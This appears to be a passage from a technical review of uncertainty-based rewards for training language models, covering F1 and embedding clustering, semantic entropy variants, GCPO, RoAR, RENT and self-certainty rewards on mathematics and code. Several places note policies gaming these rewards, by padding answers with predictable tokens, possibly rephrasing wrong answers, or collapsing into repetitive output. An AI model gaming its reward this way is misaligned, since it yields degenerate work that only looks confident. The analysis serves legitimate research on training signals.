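Yu and colleagues replaced the language-model judge's pairwise verdicts with F1, both in the training reward and when forming clusters at evaluation. They fitted the F1 threshold to the judge's verdicts and used the same threshold across datasets. The F1 version therefore still depends partly on the judge, and anyone training on a different kind of answer would probably have to run the judge on a sample of pairs to reset the threshold. An earlier version of the paper used thresholds of 0.55 for Llama, 0.70 for Qwen and 0.75 for Mistral, so "9" and "9 seasons" would count as equivalent only for Llama.

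The averages over the four datasets were:

| Policy | ECE, language-model judge | ECE, F1 | AUROC, language-model judge | AUROC, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 0.173 | 0.169 | 0.747 | 0.692 |
| Llama, CSR | 0.108 | 0.110 | 0.834 | 0.812 |
| Qwen, untrained | 0.259 | 0.197 | 0.788 | 0.749 |
| Qwen, CSR | 0.111 | 0.102 | 0.868 | 0.816 |
| Mistral, untrained | 0.201 | 0.232 | 0.743 | 0.645 |
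| Mistral, CSR | 0.130 | 0.132 | 0.805 | 0.743 |

With F1, CSR's average ECE changed by less than 0.01 on all three models. Its average AUROC fell by 0.023 for Llama, 0.052 for Qwen and 0.062 for Mistral. For every combination of model and dataset, CSR's AUROC was still higher than that of the untrained model, also measured with F1.

The ECE result is less reassuring than it looks, because F1 splits paraphrases into separate clusters. This lowers confidence, which improves the ECE of an overconfident model even if the splits are mistakes. For example, switching only the evaluation to F1 improved untrained Qwen's ECE from 0.259 to 0.197 but reduced its AUROC. In the earlier version of the paper, which used 8 samples at evaluation, F1 instead raised CSR's average ECE by 0.036 to 0.076, while AUROC fell by 0.025 to 0.074. The loss in AUROC is therefore the more consistent finding.

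That loss depends heavily on the type of answer. On HotpotQA, where most answers are names or short phrases, AUROC fell by less than 0.02 for every model. On MSMARCO, where answers are free-form sentences, it fell by 0.149 for Qwen and 0.131 for Mistral, but only 0.037 for Llama.

Most of the MSMARCO loss probably comes from using word overlap to measure uncertainty rather than from training with it. For the untrained models, where F1 affected only the evaluation, AUROC on MSMARCO fell by 0.096 for Qwen and 0.109 for Mistral. Yu and colleagues also scored the policies trained with the language-model judge by Jaccard similarity, the number of words two answers share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. Averaged over all pairs, this gave MSMARCO AUROCs 0.111 and 0.124 lower than the judge did. They applied no threshold to the Jaccard similarity, so it is only a rough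 substitute for the F1 test.

If this explanation is right, a trainer could use F1 in the reward and keep the language model for evaluation. But the experiment used F1 for both, which could hide damage from training. If a policy learned to rephrase its wrong answers, F1 would put the rephrasings in different clusters, giving low confidence as intended, while a language-model judge would merge them, giving high confidence. Scoring the F1-trained policies with the language-model judge would test both possibilities without new training.

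### Smaller judges

Evidence from a related use of F1 is less favourable. Wan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to answer questions by searching the web, and rewarded it for matching the reference answer. The agent did much worse when the reward was the F1 score itself than when it was the verdict of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a cheap language model. However, the F1 reward gives a wrong date two-thirds of the credit, while CSR uses F1 only for yes-or-no comparisons between rollouts.

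The cheaper judge agreed with a model that costs five times as much on 97.6% of the 1,176 answers, and when they disagreed, each was wrong about equally often. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* found an average difference of 1.4% in judgment accuracy between judges with 4 billion and 235 billion parameters. The smaller judge tended to reject unusual rephrasings, as F1 does, but it seems to do so far less often. For sentence-length answers, a 4-billion-parameter judge running on the trainer's own hardware may be a better compromise than F1, though it would still have to process every pair.

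Language-model judges also make mistakes. In *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions with lists as answers, a 120-billion-parameter judge agreed with human graders on 92.8% of list items, more often than a word-overlap threshold did. Judging whole groups is harder. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), judges and human experts scored the agreement within sets of five answers. Their scores matched exactly only 66% of the time and were within one point of each other 91% of the time.

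Merging identical texts before running the judge may not save many calls with CSR. When asked what office Charles Haughey held in 1989, Llama trained with CSR gave the same correct answer 16 times in 14 different wordings, which leaves 91 of the 120 pairs to judge. The untrained model used seven wordings, which leaves 21 pairs.

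## Embeddings in place of entailment checks

The word-overlap test in CSR takes almost no computation, but it separates paraphrases that use different words. An embedding model can often recognize such paraphrases and still needs much less computation than a pairwise judge.

### One model run per answer

*HEDGE* (2025), a method for detecting wrong answers to questions about images, can cluster answers by entailment or by embeddings, and compares the time each takes. For *n* answers, entailment clustering takes time proportional to $n^2 T_{\mathrm{NLI}}$, where $T_{\mathrm{NLI}}$ is the time for one entailment check. Embedding clustering takes $n\,T_{\mathrm{enc}}$ to embed the answers, plus a term proportional to $n^2 d$ to compare vectors of *d* numbers each. The number of pairs grows with the square of *n* in both methods, but comparing a pair of embeddings takes only a few hundred multiplications.

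The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which scales both vectors to length 1, multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity.

The earlier budget had 128 questions with eight 20-token rollouts each. If a question and one answer together take 30 tokens, the costs per training step are roughly:

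| Method | Model runs | Operations | Relative to generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment checks, every pair | 7,168 | 7.7 × 10¹⁴ | 2.7 times |
| Entailment checks, greedy, all answers equivalent | 1,792 | 1.9 × 10¹⁴ | 0.7 times |
| Embeddings, 355-million-parameter encoder | 1,024 | 2.2 × 10¹³ | 8% |
| Embeddings, 22-million-parameter encoder | 1,024 | 1.4 × 10¹² | 0.5% |

Comparing the vectors adds only a few million operations. The larger encoder takes about a ninth as much computation as the entailment checks, even when greedy clustering needs the fewest checks.

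Bhardwaj, Kempe and Rudner (2025), in *Embedding Trust*, timed both approaches on 20 responses of about 500 words. Embedding and scoring them took 1.8 seconds on a V100 GPU, while LUQ-Atomic, an entailment method, took 302 seconds. LUQ-Atomic compares individual statements within the responses, so the gap would be smaller for ordinary semantic entropy, which compares whole answers.

### Opposite answers with similar embeddings

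Suppose a policy gives four answers when asked what a drug does:

- A: "The drug lowers blood pressure."
- B: "It reduces hypertension."
- C: "The drug raises blood pressure."
- D: "It treats hay fever."

A and B agree, while A and C contradict each other but differ by only one word. An encoder might produce these cosine distances, which are invented for illustration:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
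| A | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.20 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.80 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

Any distance threshold loose enough to merge A with B also merges A with C. At a threshold of 0.25, A, B and C form one cluster and the entropy is 0.56, although the correct clusters have an entropy of 1.04. At 0.10, only A and C merge, which gives the correct entropy by accident because the clusters have the right sizes but the wrong members. A method like EMPO, which rewards each rollout for the size of its cluster, would then give A and C a larger reward than B.

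An entailment classifier can label A and C a contradiction, which cosine similarity cannot do. The entailment version of *HEDGE* uses this label to keep opposites apart.

Son, Hong and colleagues (2026) give a real example in *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization*. A small country demands three bushels of barley at the world price and supplies one, so it must import two. Two solutions gave the correct price, but one of them wrongly called the two bushels exports. The solution with the error had a higher average similarity to the other correct solutions, 0.788 against 0.671, on a score that combines embeddings with word overlap.

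### Embedding Semantic Entropy

Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, keep the entropy formula and replace only the clustering. For each question, their method works as follows:

1. Sample ten answers and join each one to the question, so that a bare "London" has some context.
2. Embed each text with SimCSE, an encoder based on the 355-million-parameter RoBERTa-large.
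3. For each possible number of clusters *K*, group the answers with K-medoids. This algorithm picks *K* of the answers as cluster centres, called medoids, and assigns every other answer to the nearest one, choosing the medoids to keep distances small.
4. Reject any grouping that contains a loose cluster, meaning one whose average distance to its medoid exceeds a threshold τ.
5. Choose *K* from the groupings that remain, add up the answer probabilities in each cluster and compute the entropy.

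The choice of *K* uses the Davies–Bouldin index:

$$DB = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\max_{j\ne i}\frac{S_i+S_j}{M_{ij}},$$

where $S_i$ is the spread within cluster *i* and $M_{ij}$ is the distance between clusters *i* and *j*. Compact, well-separated clusters have a low index. The method increases *K* until the latest change in the index is small relative to the previous one, with a second threshold, γ, defining "small", and then goes back one step. If that never happens, it takes the *K* with the lowest index.

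As described, the method puts all the answers in one cluster only if their embeddings are practically identical. Nine answers of "Paris" and one of "It's Paris" would form at least two clusters. If all ten texts are equally probable, the entropy would be about 0.33, when it should be 0.

The method runs without an entailment model, as Raveendran and colleagues say, but it uses the supervised version of SimCSE, which was trained on entailment data. That training moved the embeddings of two texts closer together when one implied the other and further apart when they contradicted each other. This should make SimCSE better than a general-purpose encoder at separating "raises" from "lowers".

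They tested four models with about 7 billion parameters on five datasets. Each cell gives the AUROC with entailment clusters, then with embedding clusters:

| Dataset | Falcon Instruct | LLaMA 2 | LLaMA 2 Chat | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.791 / 0.796 | 0.784 / 0.801 | 0.787 / 0.788 | 0.767 / 0.781 |
| SQuAD (Wikipedia) | 0.665 / 0.671 | 0.785 / 0.778 | 0.750 / 0.762 | 0.744 / 0.767 |
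| NQ-Open (Google queries) | 0.716 / 0.733 | 0.775 / 0.785 | 0.724 / 0.728 | 0.735 / 0.745 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.698 / 0.694 | 0.878 / 0.868 | 0.841 / 0.827 | 0.890 / 0.891 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 0.831 / 0.834 | 0.852 / 0.858 | 0.842 / 0.845 | 0.869 / 0.875 |

Embeddings did better in 16 of the 20 comparisons, but the average difference was only 0.005, and the individual scores have standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.04. Three of the four losses were on arithmetic. Wrong answers there are often just different numbers, which an encoder may place close together.

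Tuning could explain a gain of this size. For each combination of model and dataset, Raveendran and colleagues tried 9 values of τ and 50 of γ, and kept the pair with the highest cross-validated AUROC. Computing AUROC requires knowing which answers are correct. The entailment baseline had no comparable tuning. The experiments therefore support the claim that embeddings can match entailment checks on short answers, but not the claim that they are better.

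Tuning the threshold τ would also be awkward during training. The best τ averaged 0.11 for Falcon and 0.23 for LLaMA 2 Chat, and Raveendran and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to how widely each model's answers spread. Reinforcement learning changes that spread, so a threshold fitted to the initial policy could become outdated, and refitting it would take more labelled questions.

They report no timings. Their method takes 10 encoder runs per question, compared with at most 90 entailment checks. K-medoids has to run for several values of *K*, but on only ten points each time.

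### Similarity scores without clusters

One way to avoid clustering thresholds is to compute uncertainty directly from the similarities. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, were concerned about longer answers, which tend to fall into more clusters. If ten answers form ten clusters, discrete semantic entropy is always ln 10, whether the answers are nearly the same or completely unrelated. Their method first computes a total for each answer $a_i$ from its similarity to every answer, itself included:

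$$z_i = \sum_{j} e^{f(a_i,\,a_j)/\tau},$$

where *f* is the similarity of two answers and τ is a scale constant. The score, Semantic Nearest Neighbor Entropy (SNNE), is the average of $-\ln z_i$ over all the answers. The total is large when an answer has close neighbours, so a higher SNNE means more uncertainty. With cosine similarity and τ = 1, the four drug answers score −2.08. Four identical answers would score −2.39, and four with no similarity −1.74.

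Nguyen and colleagues prove that discrete semantic entropy is the special case in which pairs in the same cluster have similarity τ log(1/*n*) and all other pairs have similarity −∞, because each $z_i$ then equals its cluster's share of the answers.

For each of six models, SNNE had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy, averaged over five question-answering datasets. The gain was 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B (0.83 against 0.79) and Phi-3-mini (0.84 against 0.80), and 0.01 to 0.02 for the other four. The value of τ had little effect on the results.

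These results, however, come from the default similarity, ROUGE-L, rather than from embeddings. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Nguyen and colleagues compared it with embeddings and entailment scores on summarization and translation. ROUGE-L was clearly best on summarization and at least as good as embeddings on translation, even though the embedding model had 7 billion parameters. Graded similarity therefore seems to help without an encoder, but ROUGE-L would still rate two sentences as similar if they differed only in "raises" and "lowers".

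For long texts, Bhardwaj and colleagues compute the von Neumann entropy of the embedding similarities, the same quantity that Jenane and colleagues compute before training and use as a target. Bhardwaj and colleagues divide it by ln *n* so that it runs from 0 to 1. On biographies, book summaries and articles about trivia topics, the result predicted the share of true statements better than semantic entropy or LUQ-Atomic. When they classified topics by whether more than half the statements were true, the AUROC was about 0.90 for Llama 3.1's biographies and 0.95 for Phi 3.5's book summaries. Small and large versions of the same commercial encoders performed about equally well.

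This takes 10 to 20 responses per topic, far fewer than the 129 extra answers that Farquhar and colleagues needed for each biography. But it produces one score for the whole topic, so it can't identify which statement is false. The score was also less informative for GPT-4.1 Mini on the trivia topics, because that model's responses stay uniform in style even when they are wrong.

### Entailment checks only for undecided pairs

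Another option is to let embeddings settle the easy pairs and run the classifier on the rest. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, cluster answers in stages:

1. Merge answers with identical text.
2. Merge remaining pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.92.
3. Run DeBERTa on pairs that are still separate, and merge those with an entailment score of at least 0.8.
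4. Reconsider pairs whose entailment scores are close to the threshold, and split or merge clusters if this makes them more coherent.

Their full method also rephrases each question three ways and samples eight answers to each version. They tested the clustering separately by using it to compute ordinary semantic entropy, with 500 questions per dataset:

| Model and questions | AUROC, standard clustering | AUROC, staged clustering |
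|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, SQuAD with passages | 0.614 | 0.730 |
| Llama 3 8B, SQuAD without passages | 0.766 | 0.800 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.828 | 0.870 |
| Qwen3 14B, SQuAD with passages | 0.533 | 0.706 |
| Qwen3 14B, SQuAD without passages | 0.669 | 0.701 |
| Qwen3 14B, TriviaQA | 0.817 | 0.833 |

Staged clustering improved every result, but Tong and colleagues report neither timings nor the number of checks, and the method saves less computation than it first appears to. Suppose eight rollouts fall into clusters of 5, 2 and 1, and the first two stages find all the matches. That leaves 17 of the 28 pairs unmatched, which means 34 checks if DeBERTa runs on each pair in both directions. The original greedy algorithm needs as few as 18. The staged version needs fewer only if it compares one answer from each cluster, which would take 6 checks.

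The order of the stages also allows some contradictory answers to be merged. In the drug example, A and C have a similarity of 0.95, so stage 2 would merge them before DeBERTa could compare them. Stage 4 would not correct this, because it excludes pairs with a high contradiction score. A safer design would use embeddings only to separate answers that are far apart and run DeBERTa on those that are close. It would save less computation when most answers agree, although merging identical texts first would make up part of the difference.

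### How GCPO scales the advantage

*Why Semantic Entropy Fails* introduces Geometric-aware Calibrated Policy Optimization (GCPO), which uses embeddings inside GRPO. Like SEED-GRPO, it uses an answer key and multiplies every advantage in a group by the same factor. It aims to correct two weaknesses of entropy:

- Semantic entropy depends only on the sizes of the clusters, so it treats a near miss and a completely unrelated answer alike. The paper argues that a near miss pushes the policy in nearly the same direction as the correct answer, while an unrelated one pushes it elsewhere and makes the update noisier.
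- Entropy ignores the rewards. Sixteen different wrong answers have high entropy and teach the policy nothing, but a group with equally high entropy may include a correct answer that is worth learning from. Shrinking all high-entropy updates weakens both.

For the first problem, GCPO offers two measures. Cosine Dispersion is the average distance over all ordered pairs of rollouts, including each rollout with itself:

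$$CD = \frac{1}{G^2}\sum_{i,j} D_{ij},$$

where $D_{ij}$ is the cosine distance, limited to the range 0 to 1. The four drug answers have a dispersion of 0.36. If C repeated A instead of contradicting it, the dispersion would be 0.35, so the contradiction barely registers.

Barycentric Transport first clusters the answers with an entailment model. It averages the embeddings in each cluster to get a direction $\mu_k$, combines these into an overall direction $\mu^*$, and computes

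$$BoT = \sum_k p_k\,\frac{1-\mu_k\cdot\mu^*}{2},$$

where $p_k$ is the cluster's share of the rollouts. Rewordings within a cluster mostly average out, while distance between clusters raises the score.

For the second problem, GCPO computes Reward Dispersion, *RD*, from how far the rewards lie from their average. It runs from 0 when all rewards are equal to 1 when half have the highest possible value and half the lowest. The final advantage is

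$$\hat A_i' = \hat A_i\,(1-\alpha_G U^2)(1+\alpha_G\,RD), \qquad \alpha_G = \frac{0.6}{\ln G},$$

where *U* is either Cosine Dispersion or Barycentric Transport. With the 16 rollouts used in the experiments, $\alpha_G$ is 0.22. The table applies the version with Cosine Dispersion to three made-up groups with right-or-wrong rewards:

| Group of 16 rollouts | Semantic entropy | Cosine Dispersion | Factor on the advantage |
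|---|---|---|---|
| 8 correct, 8 with the same wrong answer, distance 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.03 | 1.22 |
| 8 correct, 8 with the same wrong answer, distance 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 1.17 |
| 1 correct, 15 different wrong answers, all distances 0.80 | 2.77 | 0.75 | 0.92 |

The first two groups have the same entropy but different factors, as intended. In the third, GCPO still shrinks the update that would reinforce a rare correct answer, the effect the paper criticizes in entropy-based methods.

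Reward Dispersion has a larger effect than the embeddings in the first two groups. It can raise an advantage by 22%, while a Cosine Dispersion of 0.40 lowers it by 3.5%. With 16 rollouts and no negative similarity between any two clusters, the Barycentric Transport score can't exceed 0.375, so it lowers the advantage by at most 3%.

Reward Dispersion needs no embeddings. It also partly offsets GRPO's bias towards questions where rewards vary little, by favouring questions where they vary a lot.

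### GCPO's results

The question-answering experiments trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on NarrativeQA (questions about books and films), Qasper (questions about scientific papers) and HotpotQA. The table gives F1 scores for these datasets and accuracy for the two mathematics benchmarks. "GRPO with semantic entropy" is a simplified version of SEED-GRPO.

| Method | NarrativeQA | Qasper | HotpotQA | MATH500 | OlympiadBench |
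|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 67.0 | 20.5 | 50.0 | – | – |
| GRPO with semantic entropy | 72.2 | 22.2 | 57.3 | 68.5 | 36.3 |
| EMPO | 61.0 | 18.1 | – | 73.0 | 36.6 |
| Full SEED-GRPO | – | – | – | 75.4 | 41.3 |
| GCPO, Cosine Dispersion | 73.3 | 24.3 | 60.0 | 74.7 | 38.2 |
| GCPO, Barycentric Transport | 73.8 | 24.4 | 60.8 | 73.8 | 37.3 |

On question answering, both versions of GCPO beat every other method in the table. Semantic entropy achieves most of the same gain over GRPO on NarrativeQA and HotpotQA, with GCPO scoring 1.0 to 3.5 points higher. That difference can't be attributed to embeddings alone, because the semantic entropy runs don't include Reward Dispersion. An ablation that used only Reward Dispersion did somewhat worse than the full method but was still competitive. EMPO's low scores are less surprising, because it trains without the correct answers.

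On mathematics, full SEED-GRPO scored 0.7 points higher than Cosine Dispersion on MATH500 and 3.1 points higher on OlympiadBench. The SEED-GRPO and EMPO figures, unlike the others, have no error bars, so they may come from runs with different settings. There is also no result for plain GRPO, which leaves unclear how much GCPO improved on ordinary training.

The paper suggests that response-level uncertainty is a poorer guide in mathematics, because a single wrong step can ruin an otherwise identical solution. Its measurements partly support this. On MATH, Cosine Dispersion had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the variance of the policy's updates, compared with 0.61 for Barycentric Transport and 0.41 for semantic entropy. On OlympiadBench, all three correlations were below 0.17, and semantic entropy had the highest.

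These changes to the advantages seem too small to produce gains of 6 to 11 points on NarrativeQA and HotpotQA. *Why Semantic Entropy Fails* also reports results for a comparison method, adapted from a system called Q-Hawkeye, that shrinks updates when rewards vary, the opposite of what Reward Dispersion does. This method also beat GRPO, with F1 scores of 71.6 on NarrativeQA and 23.5 on Qasper. If opposite adjustments both help, the GRPO baseline may have been poorly tuned. Multiplying the advantages by random factors of similar size would be a useful control.

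### Added training time

The GCPO paper reports no noticeable increase in training time but gives no measurements. Son and colleagues provide good supporting evidence for Cosine Dispersion, because their method, RoAR, also adds an embedding score to GRPO and uses the same encoder, the 22-million-parameter all-MiniLM-L6-v2. On eight B200 GPUs, with six rollouts per question and up to 3,584 tokens per rollout, computing RoAR's embedding score took about 24 milliseconds of an 81-second training step. The full run took 11.27 hours, compared with 11.34 for plain GRPO. A run that used a language model to score the rollouts took almost 22 hours and cost $43 in fees.

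Short answers take less time to generate, so embedding would take a larger share of training time on question answering. But by operation count, embedding 16 answers of 20 tokens each takes only about 1.5% as much computation as generating them with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy.

The claim is less convincing for Barycentric Transport. Its analysis of computation covers the embeddings, distances and cluster averages, but leaves out the entailment checks that form the clusters. These checks use RoBERTa-large, which is 16 times the size of the encoder. A group of 16 rollouts takes 15 checks if all the answers match and 120 if all differ. At 60 tokens per check, the checks take 0.7 to 5 times as many operations as generating the 20-token answers. The delay may still be modest, because checks run faster per operation than generation and the policy also has to process long passages. For comparison,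 EMPO's 1.5-billion-parameter judge added up to 18% to the running time.

Barycentric Transport halves the usual number of checks by testing entailment in only one direction. The first answer in a cluster is the premise, and a new answer can join if the estimated probability of entailment is at least 0.35. If the first answer is "born in Paris", a later "born in France" could join the cluster, but in the reverse order the two would probably stay separate. Cosine Dispersion scored within a point of Barycentric Transport on every benchmark in the table and was ahead on mathematics, so the entailment checks seem to add little.

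### Similarity as a reward for each rollout

GCPO gives all the rollouts in a group the same factor, so it can't use embeddings to reward one correct rollout more than another. RoAR does so by giving each correct rollout a bonus equal to its average similarity to the rest of the group. Wrong rollouts get no bonus. The similarity score is half cosine similarity and half word-overlap F1, computed on the written reasoning instead of the final answers.

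Son and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 7,000 mathematics problems. In their main run, RoAR averaged 55.5% over five benchmarks, compared with 49.5% for GRPO. They repeated both with two other random seeds, and RoAR scored 0.1 points above GRPO with one and 0.9 points below it with the other, so its average gain over three seeds was only 1.7 points. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the average gain was 1.4 points.

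They also examined the reasoning behind correct answers, using 100 problems that four differently trained models had all solved. Annotators who didn't know which model had written each solution found unresolved errors or inadequate support in 18% of RoAR's solutions and 32% of GRPO's. Rewarding similarity may therefore improve the reasoning more reliably than it improves the final score, though this check covered only one trained model per method.

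Embeddings alone gave an average accuracy of 52.0%, word overlap alone 52.8%, and an equal mixture of the two 55.5%. These figures come from single runs, and plain GRPO varied from 49.5% to 53.2% between seeds, so the ranking is uncertain. The embeddings may also have left out much of the reasoning, because all-MiniLM-L6-v2 by default processes only the first 256 tokens of a text, and RoAR's rollouts could be up to 14 times as long. Unless Son and colleagues changed that setting, the embeddings covered only the beginning of long solutions. GCPO's mathematics runs, which embed full solutions with the same encoder, would have the same problem.

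## Token entropy as a reward

Embeddings still require a second model and a comparison between rollouts. Token entropy requires neither. It is the entropy of the policy's probability distribution over the next token, so it measures how undecided the policy is at each position. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, introduced RENT (Reinforcement Learning via Entropy Minimization), which uses no answer key and rewards a rollout for low average token entropy:

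$$R(y) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t), \qquad H(p_t) = -\sum_{v} p_t(v)\ln p_t(v),$$

where *T* is the number of tokens in rollout *y* and $p_t(v)$ is the probability the policy gives to token *v* at position *t*.

Suppose the policy is certain of the next token at four positions in a five-token rollout and splits its probability evenly between two tokens at the other. The entropy is 0.69 at the uncertain position and 0 at the rest, so the reward, which is the negative mean entropy, is −0.14. A five-token rollout with two such uncertain positions gets −0.28. GRPO would make the first rollout more likely and the second less likely, regardless of which is correct.

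Each rollout has its own reward, so the signal doesn't cancel when GRPO subtracts the group mean. Entropy takes very little extra computation because the pass that computes log-probabilities in GRPO also produces the full distribution at every position. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, computing the entropy takes under a million operations per token, compared with about 14 billion for running a 7-billion-parameter policy.

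### Wording and meaning

Token entropy includes uncertainty about wording. Suppose one policy is sure that the capital of France is Paris, but replies "Paris" half the time and "It's Paris" the other half. A second policy replies "Paris" or "London" with equal probability. If "It's Paris" takes three tokens and the other answers take one, and only the first token is uncertain, the results are:

| Equally likely answers | Reward for the first | Reward for the second | Semantic entropy |
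|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris", "It's Paris" | −0.69 | −0.23 | 0 |
| "Paris", "London" | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0.69 |

The first policy has no uncertainty about the answer, but GRPO would still train it to prefer the longer wording, because the reward averages the one uncertain token with two certain ones. Adding ten fully predictable tokens to "Paris" would raise its reward from −0.69 to −0.06, so a policy can increase its reward by padding its answers.

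The entropy at a position is the same whichever token the policy then picks, so two rollouts that diverge at a high-entropy position get different rewards only if the entropy at later positions differs between them. In a long solution, the reward therefore depends mostly on how predictable the reasoning text is.

### RENT's results in 2025

Prabhudesai and colleagues trained six instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using five rollouts per question. Their benchmarks were GSM8K, MATH500, GPQA and two sets of competition problems, AMC and AIME 2024. Except on GSM8K, they trained on the same questions they tested on, though without the answers. As a control, they also trained each model with a reward only for putting its answer in the requested format. Averaging their accuracies over the five benchmarks gives:

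| Model | Before training | Format reward | RENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 15.2% | 17.0% | 20.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.8% | 40.6% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 36.3% | 37.9% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 47.7% | 49.9% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.2% | 52.8% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 53.1% | 57.7% | 60.1% |

RENT improved every model's average, by 5.7 points overall, but the format reward alone gave 2.8 points. On GSM8K, the only benchmark that tested models on questions they had not trained on, five of the six models gained at most 1.1 points over their initial accuracy and at most 1.0 over the format reward. The exception, Mistral, rose from 38.1% to 49.2%.

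*No Free Lunch* (2025) found that rewards based on a model's internal signals barely improved instruction-tuned models. For base models, which have not been instruction-tuned, these rewards matched or beat rewards for correct answers early in training.

Prabhudesai and colleagues also compared RENT with other rewards on Qwen2.5 7B. Majority voting averaged 55.9%, while random rewards and the format reward both averaged 52.8%. RENT's lead over majority voting came from the 30 AIME problems, where it scored 27.0% against 17.2%. On the other four benchmarks, majority voting averaged 0.1 points higher.

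### Self-certainty and related rewards

Several other rewards use the same probabilities. Each of these averages a different quantity over the tokens of a rollout, with *N* as the vocabulary size and $y_t$ as the token the policy actually picked:

| Reward | Quantity averaged |
|---|---|
| Token entropy | $-H(p_t)$ |
| Self-certainty | $-\ln N - \frac{1}{N}\sum_v \ln p_t(v)$ |
| Trajectory entropy | $\ln p_t(y_t)$ |
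| Probability disparity | Highest probability minus second highest |

Trajectory entropy depends on which token the policy picks. If the policy assigns probability 0.9 to "Paris" and 0.1 to "London", the two answers receive rewards of −0.11 and −2.30. Each of the other three rewards has the same value for both answers.

Self-certainty measures how far the distribution is from uniform, and it depends heavily on the least likely tokens. With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give a self-certainty of 2.08. Probabilities of 0.499, 0.499, 0.001 and 0.001 give a higher value, 2.42, although two tokens are equally likely. Token entropy is 0.17 in the first case and 0.71 in the second, so it ranks the first as more certain.

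*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes Intuitor, a method that uses self-certainty as the only reward. Training Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems with Intuitor raised its MATH500 accuracy from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% for a correctness reward. Its accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, while the correctness reward lowered it to 8.5%. The programming gain depended on the KL penalty, without which accuracy was 8.1%.

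Token entropy was less stable in their experiments. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that already tended to repeat itself learned within a few updates to output the same character for every prompt. With the 3-billion-parameter model, token entropy reached about the same peak accuracy as self-certainty, but its accuracy then declined steadily, while accuracy with self-certainty held steady for the two passes they ran.

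He et al. saw similar differences when they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics. Both entropy rewards led to repetitive text. Multiplying the token probabilities instead of averaging their logarithms led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers the product. Self-certainty and majority voting degraded most slowly.

### Training on code

Rewards that need no comparison between answers are especially attractive for programming, where two correct programs can look completely different and checking them requires test cases. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, compared the four rewards above with GRPO rewarded for passing tests. Their main policy was a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Each step used 64 of 6,753 programming problems, with 16 rollouts per problem, up to 8,192 tokens per rollout and no KL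 penalty. Accuracy on 279 LiveCodeBench problems was:

| Reward | Peak accuracy | Later accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 16.6% (step 30) | 13.9% (step 160) |
| Trajectory entropy | 15.1% (step 50) | 13.9% (step 170) |
| Probability disparity | 15.0% (step 40) | 13.3% (step 150) |
| Self-certainty | 15.2% (step 50) | 9.3% (step 200) |
| Passing tests | – | 15.4% (step 100) |

One pass over the training problems takes about 105 steps, so all four certainty rewards peaked within the first half of the first pass. With four answers to each of 279 problems, sampling error is roughly one to two points, so token entropy's early lead could be chance. The drop with self-certainty is too large to be chance.

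The outputs changed more than the accuracy did:

| Measure | Early in training | Certainty rewards, step 100 | Passing tests, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | 7,300 | 731–1,049 | 5,300 |
| Average negative log-probability per token | 1.05 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.92 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017–0.030 | 0.002 |

In the appendix, Jin and colleagues give a different account of response length. They report that, with the same default of 16 rollouts, training with token entropy, trajectory entropy or probability disparity ended with almost no entropy and responses of 8,000 tokens or more, close to the limit. With 8 or 12 rollouts, the same rewards produced short responses. Jin and colleagues don't reconcile the two accounts, which may describe different runs. Either outcome is compatible with the reward, since a short predictable answer and a long repetitive one can both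 have low average entropy.

Changing the settings delayed the collapse or changed its form. With a KL penalty, the token entropy run ended at 12.7% accuracy, with responses of about 1,000 tokens. Reusing each batch of rollouts for three rounds of updates reduced its final accuracy to 8.3%. GRPO with a reward for passing tests reached 17.7% with three rounds, but that run also clipped updates much more loosely. GRPO with the test-based reward did not collapse with 8, 12 or 16 rollouts.

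Jin and colleagues also tried random rewards, with a limit of 16,384 tokens per rollout. Random rewards gave 15.2% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 14.5% for the best certainty reward and 18.5% for rewarding passed tests.

The main exception was Qwen3-4B, where self-certainty reached 41.5% and token entropy 37.3%, both above the 34.6% reached by rewarding passed tests. Jin and colleagues suggest that certainty rewards work when the model is more capable. Size alone can't explain the result, because a 7-billion-parameter coding model collapsed, reaching at most 17.1% with certainty rewards, compared with 22.1% with tests. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* gives two conditions that may matter more: the initial model must already give good solutions substantial probability, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on the training questions.

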